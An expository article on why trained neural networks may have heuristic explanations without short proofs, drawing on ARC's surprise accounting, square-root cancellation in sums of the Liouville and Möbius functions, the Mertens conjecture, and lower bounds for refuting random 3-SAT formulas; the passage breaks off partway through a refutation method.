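# Why the behavior of trained neural networks may have explanations but no short proofs

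## What the claim says: explanations, proofs and proof length

A neural network is a computer program whose behavior depends on a large collection of numbers called weights, arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by its weights, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed function to the sums and passes the new list on. Nobody chooses the weights by hand. A training procedure starts from random values and adjusts them over many examples until the outputs are mostly right. Before relying on the resulting program, people will want to know why it works and whether they can be certain that it will.

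Mathematicians often hope that a proof will both establish a theorem and show why it is true. Some researchers suspect that a trained network can have a fairly short explanation of its good behavior while every proof of that behavior is either enormously long or establishes very little. They suspect this happens because training builds a sound main mechanism but leaves around it thousands of small effects that serve no purpose and roughly cancel. Someone explaining the network can treat these effects as unrelated and expect them to cancel, but someone proving a theorem about it has to account for the possibility that they all add up in the same direction.

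### Behavioral claims and their proofs

A behavioral claim is a statement about a network's outputs over a whole range of inputs, for instance that it classifies at least 95% of them correctly. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the general form. Let M be the network, let the inputs t and their correct labels l come from a probability distribution D, and let f be a score for the network's answer. The claim is then

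E[ f(l, M(t)) ] ≥ b,

where E is the average over D and b is some number. If f is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the left side is the accuracy, and b = 0.95 gives the example above. The claim concerns one particular set of weights. Statistical guarantees about a training procedure are a different matter, and so are the more common "local robustness" results, which say that small changes to one given input leave the answer alone.

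A proof in this scheme consists of a program C, which reads the network's weights and returns a number b, and a mathematical argument that b never exceeds the true score, whatever weights C reads. The argument is far shorter than the list of weights, so nearly all of the proof is the record of running C on the network. Gross and colleagues therefore use the length of that record as the proof length, and estimate it by counting arithmetic operations. This measures the work of checking a proof and excludes the work of devising C. They measure the tightness of the bound as b divided by the true accuracy, so a proof of "at least 76%" for a network that is right 95% of the time has a tightness of 0.8.

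Two proofs are always available. In the first, C runs the network on every possible input and reports the fraction of right answers. This bound is exact, but the proof is too long for anything but toy problems, since even a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels can take 2^784 forms, or about 10^236. In the second, C ignores the weights and returns zero. "Accuracy is at least 0%" holds for every network and takes almost no computation to check, and researchers call such a bound vacuous. The interesting proofs lie between these two, where the prover uses some knowledge of the network's internals to skip cases. That knowledge comes from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out which algorithm a given set of weights carries out.

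### The argument in premises

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, made the case against proofs in June 2024, in ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. ARC had funded the work of Gross and colleagues, admired it, and drew a discouraging lesson from it. Hilton does not number his steps, but they separate fairly cleanly:

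1. The parts of a trained network interact in many ways that are incidental to its behavior. A description simpler than the network leaves these interactions out, and they return as error terms, the differences between the description and the network.
2. A proof must bound the error terms at their worst, because a theorem has to hold however the unexamined parts combine.
3. The actual error is much smaller than the worst case only because the error terms follow no common pattern, and the absence of a pattern is very hard to prove.
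4. An explanation may assume the absence of a pattern by default, and drop the assumption when somebody points a pattern out.

Some notation shows how the first two work together. A network's margin on an input is its score for the right answer minus its score for the best wrong one. Write the margin as m + e₁ + … + eₙ, where m comes from the main mechanism and the e's come from everything else. The answer is right when the total is positive. A prover who knows only how large each e can be must assume that they all count against the right answer, and so can certify the input only if m exceeds |e₁| + … + |eₙ|. In the actual network, the e's may nearly cancel, so a smaller m may be enough. Gross and colleagues describe proof this way, as a "pessimal ablation" in which the prover replaces whatever the interpretation does not cover with the values that would hurt performance most.

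The second premise does not by itself rule out tight proofs, because a prover can compute the e's. Doing so removes the pessimism but lengthens the proof. The argument therefore depends on whether some fact about the e's with a shorter proof could replace this computation, so it rests mostly on the third premise.

ARC supports the third premise with well-known open problems. The digits of π look evenly spread, but nobody has been able to prove that they are. The Collatz conjecture says that, starting from any positive integer, repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd n with 3n + 1 always leads to 1. It too seems true because there is no apparent reason for it to fail, and natural generalizations of it are undecidable. These examples are a little too strong because they concern infinitely many digits or numbers, so a proof might not exist at all, whereas a brute-force proof always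 exists for a network with finitely many inputs.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) give a closer parallel in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*. Let N be one billion and count the primes between e^N and e^N + 1000N. Roughly one integer in a billion is prime at that size, so the expected count is about 1,000, and they are quite confident that the true count lies between 500 and 2,000. Proving even that loose range may require a brute-force check of a trillion integers with some 434 million digits each. The statement is finite, so a proof or disproof certainly exists, and the only difficulty is its length, as it would be for a network.

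None of this is a theorem about networks. Gross and colleagues, who proved accuracy bounds for a small transformer, found error terms that were small in practice but large enough in the worst case to ruin the bounds. They speculate that in many cases there is no short human-readable reason why such noise doesn't build up from layer to layer. For the reasons above, ARC believes that tight proofs about large networks are out of reach, but it has not proved this.

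### Presuming independence

The fourth premise rests on a rule that Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, made into a research problem. Suppose one has estimates of the probabilities P(A) and P(B) and knows nothing about how A and B are related. Then one presumes that

P(A and B) ≈ P(A) × P(B),

and revises the estimate if a relation turns up. Similarly, one estimates the average of a product XY by the product of the two averages. The authors claim no novelty for the rule, which the mathematician Terence Tao had stated in 2012 in essentially the same form. Their question is whether anyone can make it precise.

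The leading example is the twin primes, pairs such as 11 and 13 that differ by two. A random integer up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, there would be about N/(ln N)² twin pairs up to N, and hence infinitely many in all. The estimate can be corrected for known relations between the two events. For instance, if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd and so twice as likely to be prime. All the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%. Whether there are infinitely many twin primes is a famous unsolved problem. A proof is harder than the estimate because it has to exclude every other relation there might be, while the estimate needs only the relations that people have noticed.

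For an example from physics, suppose fifteen frictionless billiard balls start at random places on the left half of a table, each moving at one meter per second in a random direction, and we want to know where they are after 20 seconds. An exact treatment has to follow 60 numbers, the positions and velocities of all the balls. If we treat the balls as independent, four numbers are enough, and we find that each ball has a very nearly even chance of being on either side. Christiano and colleagues remark that to prove such estimates accurate for a large physical system, one would in effect have to prove that the system rarely gives rise to life, because living things are the sort of organized pattern that the estimates ignore.

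A heuristic explanation, in ARC's usage, is a best guess that takes into account whatever structure someone has pointed out and presumes there is no more. Interpretability researchers already reason this way. When they find a neuron in an image network that detects curves and feeds a later curve detector, they conclude that the first helps activate the second. A proof would also have to rule out a third neuron that cancels this effect, but the researchers assume there is none until they find one.

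One could also estimate a network's accuracy by running it on a thousand random inputs. The 2022 paper grants that sampling is often the more convincing evidence, because no overlooked consideration can upset it. But a thousand correct outputs don't explain why the network is correct, and a program deliberately scrambled to be incomprehensible could produce the same outputs. A short proof identifies the features that produce the behavior, and so shows what one could change without spoiling it. The paper argues that this benefit comes from reasoning deductively through the network's structure and not from certainty, so an argument could explain the behavior without proving it. The paper concedes that it cannot define this distinction formally.

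Losing the certainty of a proof is still a real loss. The probabilities from a heuristic argument account only for bad luck, not for the chance that someone has missed a relation. Applied to consecutive integers x and x + 1, the twin-prime reasoning predicts with probability 1 that infinitely many such pairs are both prime. But one of the two is always even, so the only pair is 2 and 3. A much subtler mistake arises with the equation a³ + b³ = c³. The same style of argument predicts a few solutions in small numbers and, with probability 1, some eventually. A search up to a million finds none, an outcome with a probability of about one in twenty under the estimate. However, an algebraic identity turns any solution into a larger one, and careful analysis shows that all large solutions would have to arise from smaller ones in this way. Since there are no small solutions, there are none at all,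 and the estimated probability that a solution exists falls from 1 to 0.

Missed relations cause the same kind of error in circuits, which are closer to neural networks. In one three-input example from the 2022 paper, two gates that are each "on" for 3/8 of inputs feed a final gate that is on when exactly one of them is. Presuming that the two gates are independent gives an estimate that the final gate is on for 30/64 of inputs, or about 47%. But the two gates share an input, and the true figure is 25%.

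There is also no agreed procedure for making such estimates. A proof verifier is a program that accepts or rejects a purported proof. A "heuristic estimator" would instead take a quantity and a set of arguments about it and return a best guess. Its proper behavior is obvious on easy examples. For the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120, its estimate should start at 20 × 4.5 = 90, move to 90.5 given that the first of these digits is 5, and reach the true sum, 78, given all twenty. A 2022 paper listed six properties that a reasonable estimator ought to have but identified none that had them all. Two years later, Christiano and colleagues still had no satisfactory way to merge two arguments that each capture part of the truth, and no defense against cherry-picked arguments. For example, it is unclear what the estimate should be if someone computes only the positive terms of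 a long sum and presents the result as an argument. Proofs don't have this problem, because one valid proof settles the matter.

### Surprise accounting on a small circuit

If an explanation need not be a proof, something besides validity has to separate good explanations from bad ones. ARC proposes to count bits. An event of probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a correctly guessed coin flip carries one. The score of an explanation is

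total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behavior given the explanation.

The first term counts each coincidence the explanation relies on, and corresponds to proof length. The second measures what the explanation leaves to chance, much as a loose bound leaves something unproved. Both are in bits, so they can be added, and a lower total is better.

Hilton's example is a circuit of logic gates. Eight true-or-false inputs feed a tree of seven AND and OR gates, with NOT gates on some of the wires. The same eight inputs feed a second tree of the same shape, and a final gate joins the two. The arrangement looks haphazard, yet the circuit outputs TRUE for all 2⁸ = 256 combinations of inputs.

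With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs has an even chance of being TRUE, so finding that all of them are TRUE carries 256 bits of surprise. An explanation can start by stating that the final gate is an OR, which takes one bit because the gate might have been an AND. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so the remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or about 106 bits.

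The next step is to compare the NOT gates in the two trees. At the eight inputs, exactly one wire in each corresponding pair has a NOT. In the seven later pairs, either both wires have one or neither does. Stating these fifteen facts takes fifteen bits. They imply that corresponding wires are negatively correlated, with a correlation of −1 at the inputs that halves after each layer of gates, reaching −1/8 at the final OR. The OR outputs FALSE only when both its inputs are FALSE, which the negative correlation makes less likely, so its probability of outputting TRUE rises from 0.75 to 0.78125. This gain is barely enough to justify the fifteen bits.

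The last observation, which adds seven more bits, is that the bottom tree has an OR wherever the top tree has an AND, and vice versa. By De Morgan's laws, which say that "not (A and B)" is the same as "(not A) or (not B)", the bottom tree is now the negation of the top one. A statement or its negation is always true, so no surprise is left.

| Explanation | Bits to state it | Bits left over | Total | Also a proof? |
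|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 | No |
| Final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 | No |
| … and the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 | No |
| … and the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 | Yes |

The middle rows show why the method is useful. They prove nothing, but the single remark about the OR gate removes more than half of the surprise. If the OR gate were the only structure, the circuit would output TRUE on every input with a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁶, so anyone who stopped there should strongly suspect that some structure was still missing. Hilton suggests deciding when to stop by comparing the total with the amount of selection that went into producing the behavior. He had drawn the top tree at random, copied and negated it, and joined the halves with an OR, so barring a fluke there was nothing more to find.

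In this example, the best explanation is also a proof, and it is much shorter than 256 separate checks. The example therefore doesn't show how something can have an explanation but no short proof. ARC says that the best explanation need not be a proof in general. A circuit that computes a cryptographic hash function, for instance, scrambles its input until the output looks random. The best explanation one would expect is to treat the output as random, but that assumption doesn't prove anything about the circuit.

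The bit counts also depend on the choice of reference class, the population of circuits from which this one supposedly came, and nobody has yet justified that choice. Counting the OR gate as one bit assumes a population in which each gate is equally likely to be an AND or an OR, and each wire is equally likely to have a NOT or to lack one. If a third kind of gate were equally likely, specifying the OR gate would take log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. In a circuit this small, the ranking of explanations would probably stay the same. For a trained network, it is far from obvious what the population should be. Christiano and colleagues had a similar problem in 2024 when they tried to define a good estimator by its average error over a distribution of problems, and the choice of distribution seemed arbitrary.

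### Three ways to lack a short proof

"This network has no short proof" can mean that no such proof exists, that nobody knows one, or that nobody could find one with reasonable effort. These claims require different kinds of evidence.

The strongest version of the claim is that no short proof exists. Only a mathematical lower bound on proof length can establish this, because it is a statement about all possible proofs. In an October 2024 research update, ARC wrote that complex properties of large models may have short heuristic arguments "even when no short proofs of those properties exist", where "short" means about as large as the model itself. ARC offers no lower bound to support this. Failed attempts to find a short proof, however many, establish only that none is known. They are some evidence that none exists when the people who made them understand the network well and can identify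 exactly where the bound became loose, because we can then ask whether anyone could supply the kind of fact that is missing.

A cryptographic example separates the remaining possibility from the other two. It starts with a circuit that always outputs 1 and has a short proof of this. A program called an obfuscator then scrambles the circuit, rewriting it so that it computes the same function but hides how. Christiano and colleagues sketch an argument that no efficient procedure, given only the scrambled circuit, could find a proof that it always outputs 1. One can build a second circuit that either computes the same function as the first or differs from it on a single hidden input, and under standard cryptographic assumptions no efficient procedure can determine which. An efficient way to find proofs would make this possible. But whoever scrambled the circuit may well have a proof, consisting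 of the original circuit, its proof, and a record of the scrambling steps, each of which a verifier can check. This proof is short by the definition used above, however hard it would be for an outsider to discover.

Obfuscation therefore does not support the claim that no short proofs exist. It does not favor explanations either, since scrambling a circuit hides the reason for its behavior just as well as it hides the proof. Finding explanations is itself hard, and ARC hopes to make it easier by adjusting the explanation step by step alongside the network's weights during training, while the structure is still forming. A fair comparison would also let a prover work alongside training.

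## Adding up a billion signs: typical size against provable size

The case against short proofs depends on the difference between how large a sum of many small terms usually is and how large it could be. Number theorists encountered this difference long before neural networks. Their sums are good examples to study because, in the simplest ones, every term is +1 or −1 and the rule for choosing the sign can be stated in one sentence.

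### Why independent signs cancel

Let X₁, …, Xₙ be independent random numbers, each equal to +a or −a with even chances, and let S be their sum. Each term averages zero, so S does too. To find how far S usually strays from zero, we average its square, which multiplies out into n² products:

E[S²] = Σ E[Xᵢ²] + Σ E[XᵢXⱼ] = na² + 0,

where the second sum runs over all pairs with i ≠ j. The first sum has n terms, each equal to a². The second has n(n − 1) terms, and independence turns each of them into E[Xᵢ] × E[Xⱼ], which is zero. The variance of S is therefore na², and its typical size is the square root of that, a√n. This is square-root cancellation. If all the terms had the same sign, every one of the n² products would equal a², and S would have size na.

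A million terms of size 0.001 typically sum to about 1, and at worst to 1,000. The smaller figure holds only if nearly a trillion cross products average out to zero, so even a slight correlation between the terms can invalidate it.

The variance leaves open how often S lands much further out. Wassily Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, gives a limit:

P(|S| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−t² / 2na²).

To derive the bound, note that for any s > 0, S is at least t exactly when e^(sS) is at least e^(st). The probability that a positive quantity reaches a given level is at most its average divided by that level. Because the terms are independent, the average of e^(sS) is a product of n equal factors, (e^(sa) + e^(−sa))/2, and comparing power series shows that each factor is at most e^(s²a²/2). So P(S ≥ t) is at most exp(ns²a²/2 − st). This is smallest when s = t/(na²), which gives exp(−t²/(2na²)). The factor of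 2 in the bound accounts for large negative sums. In the example, na² equals 1, so the chance of a total beyond 5 in either direction is below one in 100,000, and the chance of a total beyond 10 is below 4 in 10^22.

Hoeffding's inequality is a theorem about random signs, so it doesn't guarantee that a particular sum with fixed signs is small. It implies only that, of the 2ⁿ ways to assign signs to n terms, all but a tiny fraction give a small total. A prover still has to show that the assignment at hand isn't one of the exceptions.

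### The Liouville function up to 2^30

The Liouville function λ(n) is +1 if n has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, with repeated factors counted each time. For example, λ(10) = +1 because 10 = 2 × 5, and λ(12) = −1 because 12 = 2 × 2 × 3. L(x) is the sum of λ(n) over all n up to x.

These signs are deterministic, but a list of them would show little obvious order. If we treat them as independent coin flips, the sum of the first 2^30, a little over a billion, should have a size near √(2^30) = 2^15, or about 33,000. Numbers with an even count of prime factors would then make up 50% of the total, to within about 0.0015 percentage points.

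Computed values agree with this picture. Humphries (2011), in *The Distribution of Weighted Sums of the Liouville Function and Pólya's Conjecture*, cites a search by Borwein, Ferguson and Mossinghoff that went past x = 10^14. Its extreme values include −11,805,117 near x = 72 trillion and +1,160,327 near x = 352 trillion, or about 1.39 and 0.06 times √x in size. The sum does tend to be negative. George Pólya conjectured in 1919, after calculations up to 1,500, that L(x) is never positive from x = 2 onward, and the first exception is 906,150,257, not far short of 2^30. Humphries shows, under some unproved assumptions about the Riemann zeta function, that the bias toward negative values continues forever, though the sum is also positive for a definite share of all x. Coin flips have no such bias, so the random model is wrong in this detail, but the bias is only about as large as √x and doesn't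 change the estimate of the sum's size.

For a proof, the trivial bound is |L(2^30)| ≤ 2^30, which holds for any billion signs and is about 33,000 times too large. Brute force gives the exact answer in about 2^30 steps. There is also a better way, because the values of λ are related to one another. Let μ(n), the Möbius function, equal λ(n) when no square larger than 1 divides n, and 0 otherwise, and let M(x), the Mertens function, be the sum of μ(n) up to x. Then

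L(x) = M(x) + M(x/4) + M(x/9) + M(x/16) + …

*Practical Computations of the Mertens Function* (2026) recounts that Hirsch, Kessler and Mendlovic found an elementary way to compute such sums in about x^(1/2+ε) steps, for any ε > 0, however small. An exact value of L(x) can therefore be proved in roughly the square root of the number of steps that brute force takes. The saving comes entirely from how λ is built from prime factors, so there would be no shortcut for a billion signs without such a rule.

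### Sampling and deduction from the same values

In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Mike Winer of ARC uses this sum to distinguish two kinds of estimate. The goal is to estimate the average of λ over the first 2^30 integers. Suppose we evaluate λ at 1,000 of them, chosen at random, and find 520 plus signs and 480 minus signs, for a total of +40.

A sampling estimate divides by the number of values checked, which gives 40/1,000 = 0.04. It assumes that the integers we haven't checked resemble those we have. A mechanistic estimate, in ARC's sense, never makes that assumption. It starts by presuming that λ is +1 about half the time and that its values are unrelated, so the initial guess for each value is 0. Checking a value replaces its guess with a known +1 or −1 and leaves the other guesses unchanged, so the new estimate is 40/2^30, or about 0.00000004.

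If the presumption is right, the second estimate is far better. The true average is then typically about 2^−15, or 0.00003, away from zero, so the mechanistic estimate of zero is off by about that much before we check anything. A sample of 1,000 is typically off by 1/√1,000, or about 0.03, and sampling would take around 2^30 samples to match the mechanistic estimate.

If the presumption is wrong, sampling does better than the mechanistic estimate. If λ were +1 for 60% of integers, the sample average would soon be near 0.2, while the mechanistic estimate would stay close to zero until someone supplied a reason for the imbalance. Winer grants that the estimator "could have terrible performance" for this reason, but he bets that wherever it fails, some argument would correct it if supplied.

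Mathematicians have long been able to prove one of the two assumptions, that the signs balance on average. Winer writes that the other, independence, would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, which is a little loose. The hypothesis would limit the size of the total, but the individual values are not independent, since λ(2n) = −λ(n) for every n. For example, λ(5) determines λ(10). Assuming independence still predicts the sum of the signs well.

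### Proving the square-root bound

How close a prover can come to √x for every large x depends on the zeta function, ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, which mathematicians extend to complex values of s. The link is the identity

Σ λ(n)/n^s = ζ(2s)/ζ(s).

Because ζ(s) is in the denominator, each of its zeros gives rise to an oscillation in L(x), and a zero with real part β gives one of size about x^β. Excluding zeros with large real parts therefore bounds the sum. Korobov and Vinogradov, working independently, excluded them from a region that gets thinner as one moves away from the real axis. Their region yields what was, when Humphries wrote, the strongest bound that needed no unproved assumption:

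L(x) = O( x · exp(−c (ln x)^(3/5) / (ln ln x)^(1/5)) ).

Here O(…) means "at most some constant times", and c is another positive constant. The exponential factor shrinks so slowly that for large x the bound is weaker than x^0.999. With both constants set to 1 for illustration, the bound at x = 2^30 is about 7.6 million, more than 200 times the typical size.

Bernhard Riemann's hypothesis of 1859 is that all the zeros, apart from a well-understood family at the negative even integers, have real part exactly 1/2. As Humphries explains, this is equivalent to

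L(x) = O(x^(1/2+ε)) for every ε > 0.

The Riemann hypothesis holds exactly when the signs of λ cancel about as well as coin flips do. For 167 years this was the standard example of a regularity that almost everyone believed on such grounds but nobody could prove.

That changed in the autumn of 2026. On October 6, OpenAI released a batch of AI-written manuscripts. The News International's *AI makes hundreds of math breakthroughs* reported that one of them claimed there are no zeros with real part above 7/8. If correct, this would lower the exponent in the bound from 1 to 7/8. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis, developed with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification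 of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, certified the proof as correct. Because the hypothesis is equivalent to the square-root bound, that bound is now a theorem too.

This result weakens the claim about networks in one way and supports it in another. ARC drew support from famous open problems of the same kind, and one of the most famous has now turned out to have a proof, so the long record of failure was poor evidence that none existed. On the other hand, a program that computes λ takes perhaps ten lines, and the known proof is over a million times longer than that. The explanation from independent signs takes one sentence. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that the computer checks establish the theorem without explaining the proof, and the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said in IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted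 Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no human yet fully understands it.

The proof is less daunting if we measure it by the time it takes to check. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one independently written checker accepted the whole proof in just under 28 minutes. That check verifies the bound for every x, whereas a brute-force computation covers only one x. But the bound contains an unspecified constant that depends on ε, so it doesn't give a number for x = 2^30, and anyone who wants that total still has to compute it. The current proof is 17 million lines long, but Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument greatly, and nobody has shown how short the shortest proof is.

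### Sums that cancel for an algebraic reason

For some sums, mathematicians have had complete proofs of square-root cancellation since the 1940s. Take a prime p and let χ(n) be +1 if n leaves the same remainder as some nonzero square on division by p, −1 if it does not, and 0 if p divides n. Functions of this kind are called characters. Let f be a polynomial of degree d with integer coefficients that is not, modulo p, a constant times the square of another polynomial. André Weil proved that

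| χ(f(0)) + χ(f(1)) + … + χ(f(p − 1)) | ≤ (d − 1)√p.

For a cubic polynomial and a prime just below 2^30, the sum has about a billion signs, and the theorem guarantees a total of at most 2 × 2^15, or about 65,500. Under the random model, the typical size is about half that. The bound has no unspecified constants, applies to every prime, and takes one square root to compute.

It works because the signs can be used to count points on a curve. The equation y² = f(n) has 1 + χ(f(n)) solutions y modulo p, so adding up over all n shows that the number of points on the curve y² = f(x) is p plus the character sum. The curve has its own zeta function, with only finitely many zeros, and these express the character sum as a sum of at most d − 1 complex numbers. Weil's theorem, the analogue of the Riemann hypothesis for curves, is that none of these numbers is larger than √p in absolute value. For a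 cubic, this reduces a billion terms to two, whose sum is at most 2√p in size, so a prover can assume the worst case and still get a useful bound.

The same thing happened with Kloosterman sums, which add up cos(2π(an + bn*)/p) for n from 1 to p − 1. Here a and b are fixed integers not divisible by p, and n* is the inverse of n modulo p, the number for which nn* leaves remainder 1. In 1926 Hendrik Kloosterman could prove only a bound of order p^(3/4), which is several million for a prime near 2^30. Weil's methods brought it down to 2√p. The sums had been small all along, but the provable bound improved only once somebody connected them to a curve.

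The 2026 proof appears to belong to this line. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the blogger thezvi quotes Alpöge as calling his argument a descendant of the one Sergei Stepanov found for curves. Stepanov constructs an auxiliary function that vanishes many times over at each point he wants to count. The function can have only a limited number of zeros, which limits the number of points. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to vanishing many times over, and much of the new work went into building a substitute. If that account holds up, the proof works by carrying a known structure over to a setting where nobody had been able to use it, rather than by showing directly that the signs lack a pattern.

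### The Mertens conjecture

A slightly stronger claim about nearly the same signs turned out to be false. In 1897 Franz Mertens computed M(x) by hand up to 10,000 and conjectured that |M(x)| < √x for every x > 1. Thomas Stieltjes had proposed the same inequality in a letter twelve years earlier. Robert von Sterneck extended the calculations to selected values up to 5 million and suggested that |M(x)| stays below even half of √x beyond x = 200. His bound fails near x = 7.8 billion, but no computation has come close to violating Mertens's. *Computations of the Mertens Function and Improved Bounds on the Mertens Conjecture* (Hurst, 2016) calculated M(x) for every x up to 10^16. Beyond the first 200 integers, the largest ratio of |M(x)| to √x listed in *Bounds of the Mertens Function* (2020) is 0.586, at an x near 1.2 × 10^19.

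The random model predicted that the Mertens conjecture would fail, despite all this evidence from computed values. A running total of n random signs typically has size √n, but on rare occasions it grows larger. *Randomness of Mobius coefficents and brownian motion* (2021) points out that these excursions reach about √(2n ln ln n) with probability 1. The factor √(2 ln ln n) grows extremely slowly but without limit, so the total must eventually exceed any fixed multiple of √n.

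Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved the conjecture in 1985. The ratio M(x)/√x behaves like a sum of waves in ln x, one for each zero of the zeta function, and the waves usually cancel. Odlyzko and te Riele used an algorithm for finding near-coincidences among many frequencies to show that enough waves sometimes peak together to push the ratio above 1.06 and, elsewhere, below −1.009. Hurst later improved these figures to 1.826 and −1.837. None of this work identifies a specific x where the inequality fails. *On counterexamples to the Mertens conjecture* (Kim and Nguyen, 2025) shows that the first failure comes no later than about exp(1.96 × 10^19), a number with more than eight billion billion digits.

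The prover's pessimism was therefore justified here, because terms that cancel in every case anyone has computed do sometimes reinforce each other. The random model correctly predicted that the bound would fail, but a real random walk would almost certainly have broken it long before 10^19. The signs of μ therefore cancel more than coin flips would, owing to structure that the model leaves out. Treating the signs as independent is a good guide to the rough size of the sum but a poor one to its exact limits. Small differences between bounds also matter. M(x) = O(x^(1/2+ε)) is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, while the slightly stronger |M(x)| < √x is false. Stieltjes claimed a bound between these two, M(x) = O(√x), but never published a proof. *Some instructive mathematical errors* (2021) reports that most experts think it false, but the 1985 result did not settle it.

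For a network, the number of error terms matters as well as their signs. A prover could add up a million fixed terms, but the terms change with every input, so a set of weights, like the rule for λ, generates far more of them than anyone can add. An estimate that assumes independence takes no more work when there are more terms. To prove a bound, a prover has to find some structure that relates the terms, as Weil did with curves, and until someone finds it the provable size can remain thousands of times the typical size.

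## Random logical formulas: a simple reason and no short refutation

The long failure to prove the square-root bound turned out to be weak evidence that no proof existed. Random logical formulas offer better evidence because mathematicians have proved that, in some proof systems, every refutation of them must be long.

A 3-SAT formula has n variables, each true or false, and m clauses. A literal is a variable or its negation, and each clause joins three literals with OR, as in "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether some assignment of truth values makes all m clauses true. If none does, the formula is unsatisfiable, and a proof of this is a refutation. To draw a random formula, we pick three different variables for each clause, independently of the other clauses, and negate each variable with probability 1/2.

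### Counting the expected solutions

Fix one assignment. A random clause fails only if all three of its literals are false, which has probability 1/8, so the assignment satisfies all m clauses with probability (7/8)^m. There are 2^n assignments. With six clauses per variable, the expected number of solutions is therefore

2^n × (7/8)^(6n) ≈ 2^(−0.156n).

The probability that a formula has any solution is at most this expected number. For n = 1,000, that is about one in 10^47.

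This argument proves that nearly all formulas in the population are unsatisfiable, much as Hoeffding's inequality shows that nearly all choices of signs have a small sum. For a particular formula, it gives an excellent reason to expect no solution, but a refutation still has to rule out all 2^n assignments.

The expected number of solutions can also mislead. With five clauses per variable it is about 2^(0.037n), which grows with n, yet almost all such formulas are unsatisfiable. Rare formulas with enormous numbers of solutions pull up the average. Kothari, Mori and colleagues (2017), in *Sum of squares lower bounds for refuting any CSP*, cite a proof that random formulas are almost surely unsatisfiable above 4.49 clauses per variable, and *Witness of unsatisfiability for a random 3-satisfiability formula* (2013) puts the threshold at 4.267. The expected number falls below one only at about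 5.19. Between 4.267 and 5.19, someone who used it as a best guess would predict many solutions where there are usually none.

### Proof systems in which refutations are long

Resolution is the simplest way to refute a formula. Its one rule derives "A or B" from "x or A" and "not x or B". A refutation applies the rule until it reaches a clause with no literals, which nothing can satisfy. In 1988 Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved that for a random formula with a large enough constant number of clauses per variable, every resolution refutation is almost surely exponentially long in n. Their result matters in practice because virtually every complete SAT solver in use is based on resolution, according to *A Dichotomy Theorem for the Resolution Complexity of Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems*.

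In a contradictory random formula, any small group of clauses involves so many different variables that some assignment satisfies the whole group. A proof that combines only a few clauses at a time therefore never reaches a contradiction.

Sum-of-squares proofs are much stronger. They turn each clause into a polynomial equation and derive a contradiction from the fact that squares are never negative, using polynomials of degree at most d. A computer can search for such a proof in about n^O(d) steps. Kothari and colleagues show that with a constant number of clauses per variable, d must grow in proportion to n, which makes the search no faster than trying every assignment. To prove this, they construct a table of fictitious averages for products of the variables. These averages obey every clause and pass every test that a lower-degree proof could apply, even though no real distribution of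 solutions has them.

The same paper also shows how much longer a proof must be to certify a tighter bound. Suppose a constraint holds when exactly one of its three literals is true. With n^1.2 random constraints, the best assignment satisfies about 3/8 of them. Sum-of-squares proofs of constant degree can certify an upper bound of 3/4, and the bound does not drop to about 3/8 until the degree reaches roughly n^0.6. Low-degree proofs cannot rule out a pattern in which every constraint has an odd number of true literals and the four possible cases are equally common. Any two literals in a constraint would then look like independent coin flips, and 3/4 of the constraints would be satisfied because three of the four cases have exactly one true literal.

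For ordinary 3-SAT, the bound can be vacuous. Bandeira, Kunisky and Wein (2019), in *Computational Hardness of Certifying Bounds on Constrained PCA Problems*, point out that once the number of clauses per variable grows with n, the best assignment satisfies barely more than the 7/8 of clauses that a random assignment satisfies. Yet below about n^1.5 clauses, the sum-of-squares results suggest that no efficient method can certify that even one clause must fail.

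These lower bounds hold for particular proof systems, and a different system may have a short proof. In a random XOR formula, for example, a clause holds when an odd number of its three literals are true, so each clause is a linear equation modulo 2. Sum-of-squares refutations of these formulas also need a degree proportional to n, but Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, refutes them in about n³ steps. Nobody has found a comparable method for 3-SAT or ruled one out. Proving that no proof system has short refutations would settle the famous open problem of whether NP differs from co-NP.

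### A refutation from eigenvalues

Adding clauses makes a formula easier to refute, because a less tight argument is enough. *Easily refutable subformulas of large random 3CNF formulas* (Feige and Ofek, 2007) gives a method that works for most formulas with n variables and c·n^1.5 clauses, where c is a large constant. The method assumes that a satisfying assignment exists and derives a contradiction.

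1. Find pairs of clauses that agree in their second and third literals, such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃" and "x₄ or not x₂ or x₃". There are about c²n/8 such pairs. Ignore all the other clauses.
2. Count how often each variable appears with and without a negation. The two numbers nearly balance, so any assignment makes about half of all literals true, or 3/2 per clause on average.
3. Use an eigenvalue to certify that no assignment gives much more than 3/4 of the clauses a mixture of true and false literals. In a satisfying assignment, the remaining quarter or so must have three true literals.
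4. Combine these facts. If a quarter of the clauses have three true literals and the average is 3/2, then nearly all the others have exactly one. Almost every clause therefore has an odd number of true literals, and so holds as an XOR equation.
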